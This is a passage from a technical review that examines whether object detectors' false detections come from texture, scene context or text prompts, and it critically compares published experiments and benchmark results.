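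As a check, ten graduate students chose which of four textures best matched photographs from ImageNet. They agreed with the method 61% of the time, compared with 25% for random guesses. The method therefore picks up something visible in the photographs, but it is too unreliable to show that texture caused the errors.

### Shuffling the contents of a box

Lau and colleagues directly tested a detector's use of texture. They ran EfficientDet-D7 on photographs from COCO and from NAO, their collection of the detector's confident mistakes. Inside each box the detector drew, they swapped two random patches, did this three times, and ran the detector again. They repeated the procedure ten times with different patches and measured how much the confidence changed.

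The average change after the shuffle was modest. In one example, the detector labelled a shark as an airplane both before and after. Lau and colleagues conclude that detectors have a strong bias towards local texture, because the shuffle left the texture intact but made the object barely recognisable by its shape.

Three swaps can move at most six patches. Lau and colleagues don't give the patch size, and the result depends on it. If each patch is a sixth of the box's width and height, six patches cover 17% of the box, and the rest stays in place. If each is a third, six patches cover up to 67%, but a single patch may then contain a whole fin. In both cases the detector could still recognise the object by its parts. Lau and colleagues allow for this when they write that the detector relies on small subparts as well as texture.

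To find the new confidence, Lau and colleagues matched each original box with the new box that overlapped it most. If they left out cases where the detector no longer drew a box at all, the average would understate the effect of the shuffle.

The mistakes in NAO suggest that detectors use several cues. EfficientDet-D7 labelled a tiger as a zebra, which fits a reliance on stripes, although the two animals also have similar bodies. It also labelled a skull as a doughnut, which seems more likely to result from a similarity in shape. Another detector in the same family labelled a ceiling fan as an airplane. Lau and colleagues estimated how much each pixel contributed to this label and found that the blades mattered most. A fan blade resembles a wing more in outline than in surface.

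An earlier detector combined texture and shape. Peng and Saenko (2016), in *Combining Texture and Shape Cues for Object Recognition With Minimal Supervision*, trained one network on photographs from web searches to learn texture, and another on pictures rendered from 3D models to learn shape. Averaging the two networks' scores improved detection on Pascal VOC. The cues therefore seem to complement each other, but the comparison doesn't fully separate them, because web photographs also show shape.

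### Does a preference for shape make a better detector?

Geirhos and colleagues also used the four ResNet-50 classifiers they had trained as backbones for Faster R-CNN, and tested the resulting detectors on Pascal VOC.

| Pictures used to train the backbone | mAP at an IoU of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 70.7 |
| ImageNet with textures from paintings | 70.6 |
| Both | 74.0 |
| Both, then ordinary ImageNet again | 75.1 |

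Geirhos and colleagues take the improvement from 70.7 to 75.1 as a sign that shape is more useful than texture for detection, because annotators' boxes follow the outlines of objects. But the detector built on the second backbone, which was trained only on pictures with altered textures, was no better than the ordinary one, even though that backbone gave 81% shape answers in the experiment with conflicting cues. Detection improved only when the backbone was trained on both ordinary and altered pictures. The larger and more varied training set may explain the improvement as well as a preference for shape does. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, cite earlier work in which training on altered pictures may have made networks more robust for reasons unrelated to shape.

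The scores also give little information about how often detectors mistake background for objects. A rise in mAP can come from finding more objects or placing boxes better, and Geirhos and colleagues don't report how many boxes each detector drew on bare surfaces.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues dispute the claim that classifiers are inherently biased towards texture. They object to three features of the experiment with conflicting cues:

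- The textures also carried colour and small pieces of shape. A texture from a chair, for example, could include recognisable parts of a chair.
- Style transfer applied the texture to the whole picture, including the background, so the texture covered a larger area than the object did.
- The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

They also argue that a test that puts two cues in conflict measures which cue is more prominent, and that a network may not depend on the more prominent one in ordinary photographs. They therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. Their test set had 50 photographs from each of the same 16 categories. Twenty people took part and chose from written names instead of icons.

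Burgert and colleagues disrupted the shape by cutting each photograph into a grid of patches and shuffling the patches. A grid of nine breaks up the overall outline but leaves fairly large parts whole. A grid of 36 also breaks up many of the parts. They weakened the texture with a filter that smooths out small variations and preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of each viewer's accuracy on the original photographs.

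| | 9 patches shuffled | 36 patches shuffled | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| DeiT | 93.8 | 73.0 | 92.6 | 96.9 |
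| Swin | 92.4 | 71.3 | 90.6 | 94.1 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The version of ResNet-50 with basic training lost 72% of its accuracy when images were cut into 36 patches and shuffled. Each patch kept its texture, so the network can't have been recognising objects by texture alone. It lost only about 20% when the texture was smoothed. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape, meaning the contours of an object's parts.

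The EfficientNet results are particularly useful for interpreting the shuffled boxes in NAO, because EfficientDet uses EfficientNet as its backbone. The classifier kept 87% of its accuracy when all nine patches were shuffled but only 24% with 36 patches. A network that depends heavily on local shape can therefore pass a coarse shuffle almost unharmed. EfficientDet-D7's modest change in confidence after three swaps is what one would expect from such a network, so it is poor evidence for a reliance on texture. (The comparison is indirect, since D7 had further training on COCO.)

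Burgert and colleagues' conclusion also has a weakness, because they disrupted shape more strongly than texture. They measured both on scales where the original photograph scores 1. Shuffling 36 patches lowered the shape score to 0.18, while smoothing lowered the texture score only to 0.52. Networks might lose much more accuracy if a filter removed as much texture as the shuffle removed shape. Such a filter is hard to find, because stronger smoothing also blurs the edges. Gaussian blur lowered the texture score to 0.35 but also lowered the shape score to 0.66. They report similar patterns with other filters. They also acknowledge that shuffling adds artificial edges between the patches, which may confuse a network for reasons unrelated to shape.

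Part of the disagreement is over what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues count rows of bottles as a texture and accept that a texture can contain small shapes, while Burgert and colleagues would call the contours of a single bottle local shape. Neither experiment suggests that older classifiers depend much on an object's overall outline, since ResNet-50 with basic training kept 83% of its accuracy when nine patches of the image were shuffled.

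### Newer networks

Modern training raised the accuracy that ResNet-50 kept after the finer shuffle from 27.6% to 61.8%, with no change to its design. ViT, DeiT and Swin are transformers, a more recent type of network that can compare distant parts of a picture directly. ViT's results are close to those of ResNet-50 with modern training, although researchers have often described transformers as relying more on shape. DeiT and Swin did better on the finer shuffle.

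CLIP, which learned to match pictures with text, was the network closest to people on both shuffles and on smoothed texture, and second only to EfficientNet in greyscale. Burgert and colleagues suggest that learning from text leads a network to use cues more as people do. But CLIP's lead over DeiT on the finer shuffle is small (75.8% to 73.0%), and the networks differ in their training pictures as well as their use of text.

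The type of picture also matters. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 from scratch on satellite and aerial photographs, smoothing the texture reduced its accuracy much more than it did on everyday photographs. This may be relevant to detectors on drones, such as the one that labelled bushes and rocks as people. However, the labels in the aerial collections are categories such as fields or residential areas, which differ mainly in texture. Detecting people from the air is a different task, and a detector trained for it may learn to use other cues.

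### What this means for bare surfaces

A detector could plausibly mistake a material for an object because the two share a texture. A bare surface such as gravel has no object outline, so a false detection there must come from the texture, small shapes within it, a chance arrangement of edges or the surrounding scene. The experiments with conflicting cues show which cue a network favours when both are present, and Burgert and colleagues' main tests show how well a network performs when one cue is weak. For gravel, a network's response when texture is nearly the only cue matters more.

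Classifiers can still get some information about an object's class from texture alone. When Burgert and colleagues suppressed two of the three cues at once, accuracy was highest with only shape left, lower with only texture and near zero with only colour. Hoak and colleagues' finding that classifiers confidently label synthetic textures also supports this.

Unlike these classifiers, a detector can reject a patch, and its training includes a lot of background. Textures that often appear on unlabelled surfaces, such as grass, should therefore cause few errors. The risk is greater for textures that appear almost only on labelled objects. If nearly everything with black and white stripes in the training photographs is a zebra, the detector may not learn to check for a head and legs as well. It could then mistake a striped awning for a zebra if it had not been trained on any striped awnings.

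The idea that detectors go by texture is still an inference from work on classifiers and from how detectors learn. The car in the water is a false detection on a bare surface, but it came from an older detector with fixed features and seems to have involved edges. Lau and colleagues tested a neural-network detector, but they used boxes around objects, and their shuffle could not separate texture from parts. Hoak and colleagues list object detection as future work.

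Researchers could test directly whether detectors go by texture by running one trained on COCO on the 5,640 texture photographs that Hoak and McDaniel used, after removing any that show one of COCO's 80 classes. Any box the detector drew on the remaining photographs would be false. They could then cut the contents of each false box into nine patches and shuffle them, and repeat this with 36 patches. If the detector's confidence stayed high after both shuffles, texture would be the likely cause. If it fell only with 36 patches, the detector was probably responding to small shapes that resemble parts of an object. If it fell with nine, that would suggest the detector was responding to a larger arrangement of edges, like the one that led a detector to mistake water for a car.

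## Does the surrounding scene cause false detections?

A detector that has learned to expect sheep on hillsides might mistake a boulder there for a sheep. It might also miss a real sheep in a place where sheep seldom appear. There is good evidence for such misses, since detectors miss many more objects after researchers move the objects to a different scene. There is much less evidence that a scene can make a detector report an object that isn't there, partly because the main experiments used only scenes in which a detector had found nothing.

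### How a scene could change a score

People rely on the scene when an object is hard to see. *Empirical Upper Bound, Error Diagnosis and Invariance Analysis of Modern Object Detectors* (Borji, 2020) reproduces a demonstration from the vision researcher Antonio Torralba's work, in which a blurred shape looks like a car in one picture and the same shape, turned 90 degrees, looks like a pedestrian in another. Torralba modelled the scene's influence by relating simple statistics of the whole scene to the objects in it.

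Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability theory, shows how to combine the scene with the appearance of a patch:

odds of a sheep = odds of a sheep in this kind of scene × appearance ratio

The appearance ratio says how many times more often a patch looks like this when it contains a sheep than when it doesn't. Suppose 1 in 100 candidate boxes on pasture contains a sheep, but only 1 in 10,000 in car parks. To keep the example simple, suppose also that each patch has the same appearance ratio in both places. Turning the odds back into probabilities gives:

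| Patch | Appearance ratio | Probability on pasture | Probability in a car park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view of a sheep | 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Distant sheep | 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Woolly-looking boulder | 150 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Plain gravel | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |

With a threshold of 0.5, a detector that followed this rule would report both the distant sheep and the boulder on pasture, but neither in a car park. The scene makes almost no difference to the clear sheep or the plain gravel. The scene can therefore determine whether the detector reports a patch that already looks somewhat like an object, but it shouldn't make the detector report a sheep on plain gravel.

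The rule works well only if the odds for the scene are right. People often photograph pastures because there are sheep on them, so a detector may learn odds of 1 in 100 from its training photographs. For a camera on a hillside that sheep rarely visit, the right odds might be 1 in 10,000. The boulder should then get 0.01, but the detector would still give it 0.60.

Detectors don't contain this formula, but training pushes their scores towards the frequencies in the training photographs. A network with information about the surroundings may therefore learn something similar. Using the surroundings can also prevent mistakes, for example if the network learns that airplanes do not appear underwater. Barnea and Ben-Shahar found in *Exploring the Bounds of the Utility of Context for Object Detection* that knowing which objects tend to appear together can often improve detection a lot, although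 it can't correct badly placed boxes.

### What reaches the detector from outside the box

*Evaluating Context for Deep Object Detectors* (Kayhan and van Gemert, 2022) divides detectors into three groups by how they handle the area around a box. R-CNN cuts each region out of the photograph before passing it to the network, so nothing outside the region can affect its score. Faster R-CNN runs the network on the whole photograph and then cuts out the features for each region. These features retain some information about the surroundings because each one depends on a wide area of the photograph. YOLO and most other single-stage detectors don't cut anything out.

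Kayhan and van Gemert built an artificial test from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes. They divided each test picture into quarters. The top left quarter showed either a pullover or a shirt, and the network had to decide which. The other three were black or showed other garments. They trained a small network of each type five times for each arrangement and measured its average accuracy:

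| Other three quarters | Region cut from the picture | Region cut from the features | No cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 87.9% | 88.1% | 86.9% |
| Random garments | 87.9% | 86.7% | 83.7% |
| Garments that match the class 75% of the time | 87.9% | 89.3% | 90.4% |
| Garments that always match the class | 87.9% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Always match in training, swapped in the test | 87.9% | 1.8% | 0.0% |

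Random guessing would give 50%, so an accuracy near zero means the networks followed the surrounding garments even when the pullover or shirt contradicted them. They depended on the surroundings much less when the garments matched only 75% of the time. Accuracy was then only 1.2 and 3.5 points higher than with black quarters.

The surroundings in ordinary photographs are rarely a perfect guide to an object's class. They come closer when the camera is fixed, as with the kerb beside the parking space. The test also always had a garment in the top left quarter, so it shows that surroundings can change an object's label, but not that they can make a network report something in an empty space.

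### How much the surroundings reveal

Zlotnikov and colleagues cite an experiment in which Xiao and colleagues showed that networks can classify pictures from the background alone. Borji measured how much the surroundings reveal about objects in detection datasets. He trained a large classifier, ResNet-152, on the contents of annotators' boxes, on boxes enlarged to include some surroundings, and on the surroundings without the object. These are the accuracies when the training and test pictures were of the same kind:

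| Picture | Pascal VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Object only | 94.8% | 86.7% |
| Object in a box enlarged by a factor of 2 | 91.3% | 87.3% |
| Surroundings only, same enlarged box | 79.6% | 69.7% |
| Surroundings only, whole photograph | 73.5% | 63.4% |

A classifier shown only the surroundings, with the object hidden, could name the object correctly for about two thirds of the boxes in COCO. Always answering "person" would be correct for about 30% of the labelled objects in COCO's validation set. But the surroundings include other objects as well as surfaces. If the hidden object is one sheep in a flock, the classifier can guess the answer from the other sheep. The result is therefore only weak evidence of how strongly an empty hillside suggests a sheep.

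The surroundings added little when the object was visible. The best enlargement raised accuracy on COCO from 86.7% to 87.7%, and every enlargement lowered it on VOC. This fits the sheep example, where the scene hardly changed the score of an animal in clear view.

The surroundings matter more for small objects than for large ones. Borji tested several detectors on altered COCO photographs, including FCOS, a single-stage detector without anchors. In one version he removed the background and kept all the objects. In two others, each picture contained a single object on white or on random noise. The table gives mAP, COCO's usual score. Small objects cover less than 32 × 32 pixels and large ones more than 96 × 96.

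| Pictures | All objects | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 42.8 | 26.5 | 46.9 | 54.5 |
| Background removed, all objects kept | 43.6 | 22.1 | 48.8 | 58.7 |
| One object on white | 34.5 | 8.5 | 39.8 | 55.2 |
| One object on noise | 34.2 | 9.4 | 39.5 | 54.8 |

FCOS detected large objects slightly better without the background. Its score for small objects fell by 4.4 points when the background disappeared and by another 13.6 when the other objects disappeared too. Neighbouring objects may therefore help it more than surfaces such as grass or pavement.

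However, giving each object its own picture turned 5,000 photographs into 36,781, which gave the detector many more chances to draw false boxes. COCO's scoring program counts false boxes separately by size, so many small false boxes on the white areas could have lowered the score for small objects even if FCOS recognised those objects as well as before.

Borji also pasted nine kinds of object, such as a bear, a train and an oven, into 100 fashion photographs, following an earlier experiment by Rosenfeld and colleagues. Four detectors reached average precisions between 50 and 65 at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Average precision across the detectors was 87 for bears but 6 for surfboards. Borji saw no dramatic failure overall and noted that surfboards and ovens seemed a little hard for people too. The experiment didn't include the same cut-outs in suitable scenes, so we can't separate the effect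 of the scene from the difficulty of the cut-outs.

### Moving objects to other scenes

Two studies moved objects to different scenes on a larger scale. Lau and colleagues concluded that detectors hardly use the background, but Zlotnikov and colleagues concluded that detectors depend on it heavily.

Lau and colleagues tested the effect of the background by editing photographs from COCO and from NAO, their collection of photographs on which a detector made confident mistakes. In each photograph, they used Mask R-CNN to outline the object it was most confident about, then replaced everything else with an underwater scene, a beach, a forest, a road, a mountain or the sky. They matched the box on the new picture with the box on the original and compared the confidence scores. The average change was small for both collections.

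Lau and colleagues drew the same conclusion using integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each pixel contributes to a score. It starts from a reference picture, often plain black, and gradually turns it into the photograph while tracking how the score responds to each pixel. For 1,000 random photographs, they calculated what share of the total contribution to EfficientDet-D4's top-scoring box came from pixels inside that box. For most classes, it was more than half.

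The surroundings can still have considerable influence when more than half of the contribution to the score comes from inside the box. If 60% comes from inside, 40% comes from the surroundings. Contributions can also be negative, so if one part of the background raises the score and another lowers it by the same amount, the two cancel in the total.

Lau and colleagues think detectors should use the background more. A detector that labels a shark as an airplane, for example, could have given that label a lower score because the object was underwater. Other researchers have trained separate models to predict whether an object suits its scene. *Common Inpainted Objects In N Out of Context* (Yang, 2026) describes such models and a collection of COCO scenes with computer-generated objects, only some of which fit.

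In the NAO experiment, many of the labels that Mask R-CNN gave to objects were presumably wrong. If the original scenes had caused these mistakes, changing the scene should have lowered the model's confidence in many of them. Its confidence changed little on average, which suggests that the objects were the main cause. This finding applies to recognisable objects such as sharks and coins, not to bare surfaces.

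### A scale from pizzeria to zen garden

Zlotnikov and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN, YOLO26 and three DETR-type detectors (Deformable DETR, RF-DETR and D-FINE). They cut objects out of COCO photographs and pasted them into photographs from Places365, a collection of about 1.8 million pictures of 365 kinds of scene. For each object, they chose 30 backgrounds ranging from unsuitable to very suitable.

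They measured how well an object suits a scene by normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI = log₂(P(o,p) / (P(o) × P(p))) / −log₂ P(o,p)

P(o) is the share of all photographs that contain the object, P(p) is the share that show this kind of place, and P(o,p) is the share that do both. The result lies between −1 and 1, and is 0 if the object is as common in this kind of place as in photographs generally.

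For example, suppose 1 in 50 photographs contains a sheep and 1 in 100 shows a pasture. If sheep were no more common on pastures than elsewhere, 1 in 5,000 photographs would show both, and the NPMI would be 0. If half of all pasture photographs contain sheep, 1 in 200 photographs shows both (P(o,p) = 0.005), which is 25 times as many, and the NPMI is 4.64/7.64 = 0.61. If sheep are ten times rarer on pastures than elsewhere, the NPMI is −3.32/15.6 = −0.21. Values only slightly below zero can therefore indicate a strong mismatch. Zlotnikov and colleagues report an NPMI of +0.87 for pizza with a pizzeria, about 0 with an indoor pub and −0.18 with a zen garden.

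Places365 has no labels for individual objects, so the researchers used YOLO-World to find COCO's 80 classes in its images. This makes the measure partly circular. If YOLO-World reports sheep on empty hillsides, hillsides will seem more suitable for sheep than they are. Values calculated from the five tested detectors' own results correlated with the YOLO-World values at 0.68 to 0.78, but these detectors may share some of YOLO-World's mistakes.

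The main test used 1,079 photographs that each contained one labelled object, from 30 of COCO's classes. With a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors' results changed as follows:

| Detector | Missed objects | False positives | All boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | +90% | −61% | −44% |
| D-FINE | +152% | −33% | −31% |
| YOLO26 | +159% | −48% | −36% |
| RF-DETR | +184% | −53% | −43% |
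| Faster R-CNN | +227% | −42% | −35% |

These are relative changes. If a detector missed 10 of 100 objects in their original scenes, a 227% increase would mean it missed 33 and still found the other 67.

### Why the two studies disagree

Zlotnikov and colleagues also checked whether the missed objects had received low scores or no suitable box at all. They counted the objects for which the detector drew any box with an IoU of at least 0.5, even if its score was as low as 0.01. They calculated the change in score only for objects that had such a box both before and after the move. The table divides the new scenes into five equal groups by how well they suited the object:

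| Group | NPMI | Objects with a matching box | Average score, where a box remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least suitable | −0.40 to −0.19 | −22.5% | −3.3% |
| Second | −0.19 to −0.11 | −7.3% | +0.3% |
| Middle | −0.11 to −0.05 | −3.6% | +0.8% |
| Fourth | −0.05 to 0.04 | −5.9% | +0.7% |
| Most suitable | 0.04 to 0.74 | −9.9% | −0.6% |

How lost boxes are counted may explain most of the disagreement. Lau and colleagues compared the scores of matched boxes and do not say how they treated objects that lost their box. Suppose 100 objects have an average score of 0.90, and the change of scene has the effect shown in the first row. About 22 objects lose their box and the rest average 0.87, so comparing only the remaining boxes shows a drop of 0.03. If the missing boxes counted as 0, the average would fall to about 0.67.

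The choice of objects probably contributed too. Lau and colleagues kept only the object detected with the highest confidence in each photograph. That object is likely to be large and clear, and the scene should matter least for such objects.

Pasting an object into a new picture can itself make it harder to detect, because the lighting or edges may look wrong. Zlotnikov and colleagues tried five ways of blending objects into backgrounds and got similar patterns with all of them. But they also ranked backgrounds by how the object's and scene's names are spelled, which is unrelated to how well the two suit each other. Averaged over these backgrounds, detectors still missed 40% to 126% more objects. Part of the increase may therefore come from changing the background at all, whether or not the new one suits the object.

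Unaltered photographs avoid this problem. Zlotnikov and colleagues used a classifier to identify the kind of scene in each COCO validation photograph and divided the labelled objects into five groups by how well they suited the scene. The detectors missed between 29% and 66% more objects in the least suitable group than in the middle one. The groups contain different objects, though, and the least suitable group may have more small or partly hidden ones. The pasted pictures control for these differences and the unaltered photographs rule out pasting errors, so together they make a good case that an unusual scene causes detectors to miss objects.

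### Why the best results came from middling scenes

In both tests, detectors did best when the object was about as common in the scene as elsewhere. In the unaltered photographs, they missed 8% to 23% more objects in the most suitable group than in the middle one. The simple rule from the sheep example doesn't predict this, because under that rule a pasture should always help detectors find sheep.

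Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that detectors learn a narrow range of ways for objects to appear in familiar scenes. A pasted object may have the wrong size, lighting or position for a scene in which that object often appeared during training.

The choice of backgrounds could also explain the result for the pasted pictures. Zlotnikov and colleagues excluded every background that contained a detectable object. An ordinary pizzeria has tables, chairs and people, so the remaining pizzerias must have been unusual. The mix of objects might explain the result for unaltered photographs, which the choice of backgrounds can't. Kitchens suit spoons and bowls very well, and these are often small and crowded together. To find out whether objects are harder to detect because they suit the scene, researchers would have to compare objects of the same class and size across scenes.

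### Scenes on which detectors found nothing

Both studies used backgrounds in which a detector found no objects. Zlotnikov and colleagues filtered theirs so that they could attribute every box to the pasted object. This filter would have removed a hillside where the detector reported a sheep that wasn't there. The experiments therefore left out the scenes most likely to cause false detections, so the fall in false positives may not mean that an unusual scene makes detectors more cautious.

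The original backgrounds, on the other hand, contained whatever happened to be there, including unlabelled objects. Taking them away was bound to remove some false positives. Zlotnikov and colleagues also replaced the backgrounds of 4,952 COCO photographs with artificial ones and kept all the objects. False positives fell by an average of 41% on plain colours, 37% on smooth gradients and 52% on blurry noise. The fall on natural scenes was between 33% and 61%, so most of it may come from the loss of the old background, whatever replaced it. (The comparison is loose, since the test on natural scenes used only photographs with one labelled object.)

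About 59% of the false positives remained when plain colours replaced the background. These were probably mostly wrong labels, duplicates and badly placed boxes on the objects. The other 41% depended in some way on the original background. They include boxes on unlabelled objects, boxes on bare surfaces, and boxes whose scores the scene had raised above the threshold. The experiment doesn't separate these groups.

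At first sight, Borji found the opposite, with detectors drawing large numbers of boxes on empty areas. Dividing his totals by the 36,781 pictures, each with a single object, gives:

| Detector | Boxes per picture, white background | Boxes per picture, noise background |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| RetinaNet | 28.0 | 41.9 |
| FCOS | 35.4 | 63.1 |
| SSD | 60.8 | 97.1 |

Borji gives no score threshold for these counts. COCO's scoring program accepts up to 100 boxes per picture, and SSD, an older single-stage detector, produced nearly that many on noise. Most of the boxes probably had very low scores, which would explain why Zlotnikov and colleagues found fewer false positives on plain backgrounds with a threshold of 0.25. Some of the boxes were around the object, not on the empty area.

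Comparing the white and noise backgrounds is more useful because neither suggests a particular object. Noise produced 50% to 78% more boxes than white for the three single-stage detectors, but only 3% more for Faster R-CNN. Texture alone can therefore cause weak detections, and Faster R-CNN's first stage may filter out many of them.

Some scenes in the unaltered COCO photographs do cause false detections. For three of the five detectors, false positives were 1.4% (YOLO26), 6.5% (RF-DETR) and 8.3% (Faster R-CNN) more common in the least suitable group than in the middle one. These differences are small, and the groups are based on labelled objects. A sheep falsely detected on an empty hillside can't be assigned to a group because there is no labelled sheep beside it. A better analysis would calculate the NPMI between the scene and the class that the detector assigns to each false box. If scenes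 cause false detections, these classes should suit their scenes better than the classes of similar-looking boxes that the detector rejected.

### Erasing the object

A more direct test is to remove an object from a photograph and see whether the detector still reports it. Kayhan and van Gemert came close to this by blacking out the annotated object boxes in COCO photographs. They then measured how often a detector gave the correct class at the hidden object's location. R-CNN, which has no access to the surroundings, was right about 1.3% of the time, as often as random guessing among 80 classes. Faster R-CNN was right far more often, and YOLOv3 was more accurate than Faster R-CNN.

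They also did the reverse and painted everything outside the box black. YOLOv3 was 4.7% more accurate with only the surroundings than with only the object. With the object hidden, both Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 could still identify traffic lights, but their accuracy for dogs and fire hydrants fell by more than 70%. Without the surroundings, Faster R-CNN lost 61% of its accuracy for bottles, and YOLOv3 lost more than 65% for handbags, books and baseball gloves.

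However, a black rectangle still shows the detector the hidden object's position, size and proportions. A tall, narrow black box above a road looks like a traffic light. YOLOv3 was 3.5% better at identifying televisions when the screen was hidden, possibly because a black rectangle in a living room looks like a television that is switched off. Kayhan and van Gemert also do not give a minimum confidence score for a correct answer, so some of these detections might not appear at a normal threshold.

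Filling the gap with plausible background would make a fairer test. Zlotnikov and colleagues did this for a different purpose. They moved objects within 1,355 photographs by up to 40% of the picture's size and used a program called LaMa to fill each vacated spot with matching background. If the scene made a detector report the object in its old place, false positives should have increased.

When an object was moved within a photograph, detectors probably seldom reported it in its old place, unless the move also removed a similar number of other false boxes. False positives across the whole picture changed by between −4.6% (YOLO26) and +5.8% (Deformable DETR), averaging about +1%. For comparison, if a detector normally draws two false boxes per photograph, reporting the missing object in its old place in one photograph in ten would raise false positives by 5%. After the smallest moves, the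 object may still have covered part of its old place, which would make the test less sensitive.

Detectors may be more likely to report an object that is absent when the same layout appears repeatedly. In the checks for missing parts described in *Hallucination In Object Detection*, each part has a fixed place, so the surroundings predict the part almost perfectly, as the neighbouring garments did in the artificial test. COCO's photographs come from many different places, so tests on them may underestimate how often the scene causes false detections in such checks or in images from a fixed camera.

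## Do detectors that take text prompts make fewer of these errors?

Nobody appears to have tested whether detectors that take text prompts draw fewer boxes on bare surfaces than detectors with a fixed list of classes. Text-prompted detectors learn from far more kinds of object and material than COCO's 80 classes, which should help them tell a boulder from a sheep. But each prompt also adds another possible mistake, and the result can change with the wording.

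### Scoring a region against a phrase

An open-vocabulary detector turns the user's phrase into a list of numbers and each candidate region into another list of the same length. Training makes the two lists more similar when the phrase describes the region. The detector then converts the similarity, which runs from −1 to 1, into a score. Typically it uses the same formula as RetinaNet, with the raw number

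z = a × similarity + b

where training sets a and b. Suppose a is 40 and b is −10, and someone asks for "sheep" in a photograph of an empty hillside. The last row shows a real sheep for comparison.

| Region | Similarity to "sheep" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Grass | 0.05 | 0.0003 |
| Fence post | 0.08 | 0.001 |
| Woolly-looking boulder | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Real sheep in another photograph | 0.35 | 0.98 |

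The boulder is a mediocre match, but it is the best one on the hillside, and a threshold of 0.3 would accept it. In *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out that these scores are generally meant for ranking candidates and are not reliable probabilities that the object is present. They list background texture, neighbouring objects and overly large boxes among the causes of misleadingly high scores. The score also depends on the wording of the prompt. If the phrase "woolly animal" had a similarity of 0.27 to the boulder, the score would rise from 0.40 to 0.69.

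Training can make this worse. Detectors such as Grounding DINO learn partly from phrases in captions, which usually name something in the picture. A detector learns more from these examples about where an object is than about whether it is there. Users can also ask for as many objects as they like. If a detector makes a false detection for 2% of absent objects, a user who asks for 100 absent objects will get two false detections per photograph on average.

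### SAM 3's presence score

SAM 3, which Meta released in November 2025, handles the two questions separately. It takes a short noun phrase, such as "striped cat", and outlines every matching object in the picture. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, based its detector on DETR and added a part that judges the whole picture. This part gives one presence score for each phrase, and the final score of each candidate is

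final score = score if the concept is in the picture × presence score

If the boulder gets 0.9 from the first part and the presence score for "sheep" is 0.1, the final score is 0.09, well below SAM 3's threshold of 0.5. If a real sheep in the corner of the same photograph raises the presence score to 0.98, the boulder's final score becomes 0.88, and SAM 3 reports two sheep. The presence score can therefore prevent false detections in a photograph with no sheep, but it can't distinguish a boulder from a sheep in the same picture.

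The presence score also lets the scene influence the result directly. Carion and colleagues introduced it because recognising an object can require evidence from the whole picture, while placing a box is a local task. The score is in effect an image tag, like the ones that Azure's service attached to Shane's hillsides. If green slopes raise the presence score for "sheep", every sheep-like boulder on them becomes more likely to be detected as a sheep. During the stage of training that introduces the presence score, the program doesn't correct the candidates' own scores on pictures without the concept, so it has to use the presence score to reject candidates in those pictures.

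SAM 3 gets more training than a simple tagger in rejecting phrases. Its main training set has 5.2 million pictures and 146.1 million pairs of a picture and a phrase. In 88.5% of the pairs, or about 25 per picture, the phrase names something that is not in the picture. Someone has to check that these things are absent, because the vocabulary is unlimited and a picture can contain things that nobody labeled.

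Many of these phrases are hard negatives, chosen because an earlier version of SAM 3 wrongly matched them to something in the picture. The procedure starts with a phrase that annotators have confirmed, such as "gray Siamese cat". A program looks up related concepts, such as "tabby cat" or "Chihuahua", and a language model generates others that look similar. That version of SAM 3 then searches the picture for each one. The program drops a phrase as too easy if SAM 3 finds nothing. It also drops the phrase if SAM 3's outline doesn't overlap enough with the labelled cat, because an outline elsewhere in the picture could be a real Chihuahua.

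This last check is sensible, but it excludes many mistakes on background. If SAM 3 outlines an unlabelled patch of rock when asked for a sheep, the outline overlaps no labelled object, so the program discards the example. The mistake can become a hard negative only if annotators have already outlined and labelled the rock.

### Measuring whether a detector can return nothing

Carion and colleagues tested SAM 3 on a benchmark called SA-Co/Gold, in which 84.4% of the phrases name absent things. For each picture and phrase, they recorded whether the detector returned anything and whether the concept was there. They summarised the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

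MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of pictures with the concept in which the detector returned something, and FN is the number in which it returned nothing. FP and TN are the same counts for pictures without the concept. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.

Suppose a test has 156 pictures with sheep and 844 without. A detector that responds to 140 of the pictures with sheep and 84 of those without scores 0.69 on this measure. If it responded to only 17 of those without, it would score about 0.88. But a detector that responded to 81 of the pictures with sheep and none of the others would also score 0.69, because the measure, like AP, combines missed objects with false detections. A false outline beside a real sheep does not lower this score, but it does lower a separate score for the quality of the outlines.

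The following table gives the MCC on SA-Co/Gold, averaged over its seven parts:

| System | MCC |
|---|---|
| Grounding DINO-T | 0.15 |
| LLMDet-L | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.29 |
| DINO-X | 0.38 |
| APE-D | 0.40 |
| OWLv2, best version | 0.57 |
| SAM 3 | 0.82 |
| People | 0.94 |

(Gemini 2.5 Flash is a general vision-language model from 2025. The others, apart from SAM 3, are earlier detectors that take text.)

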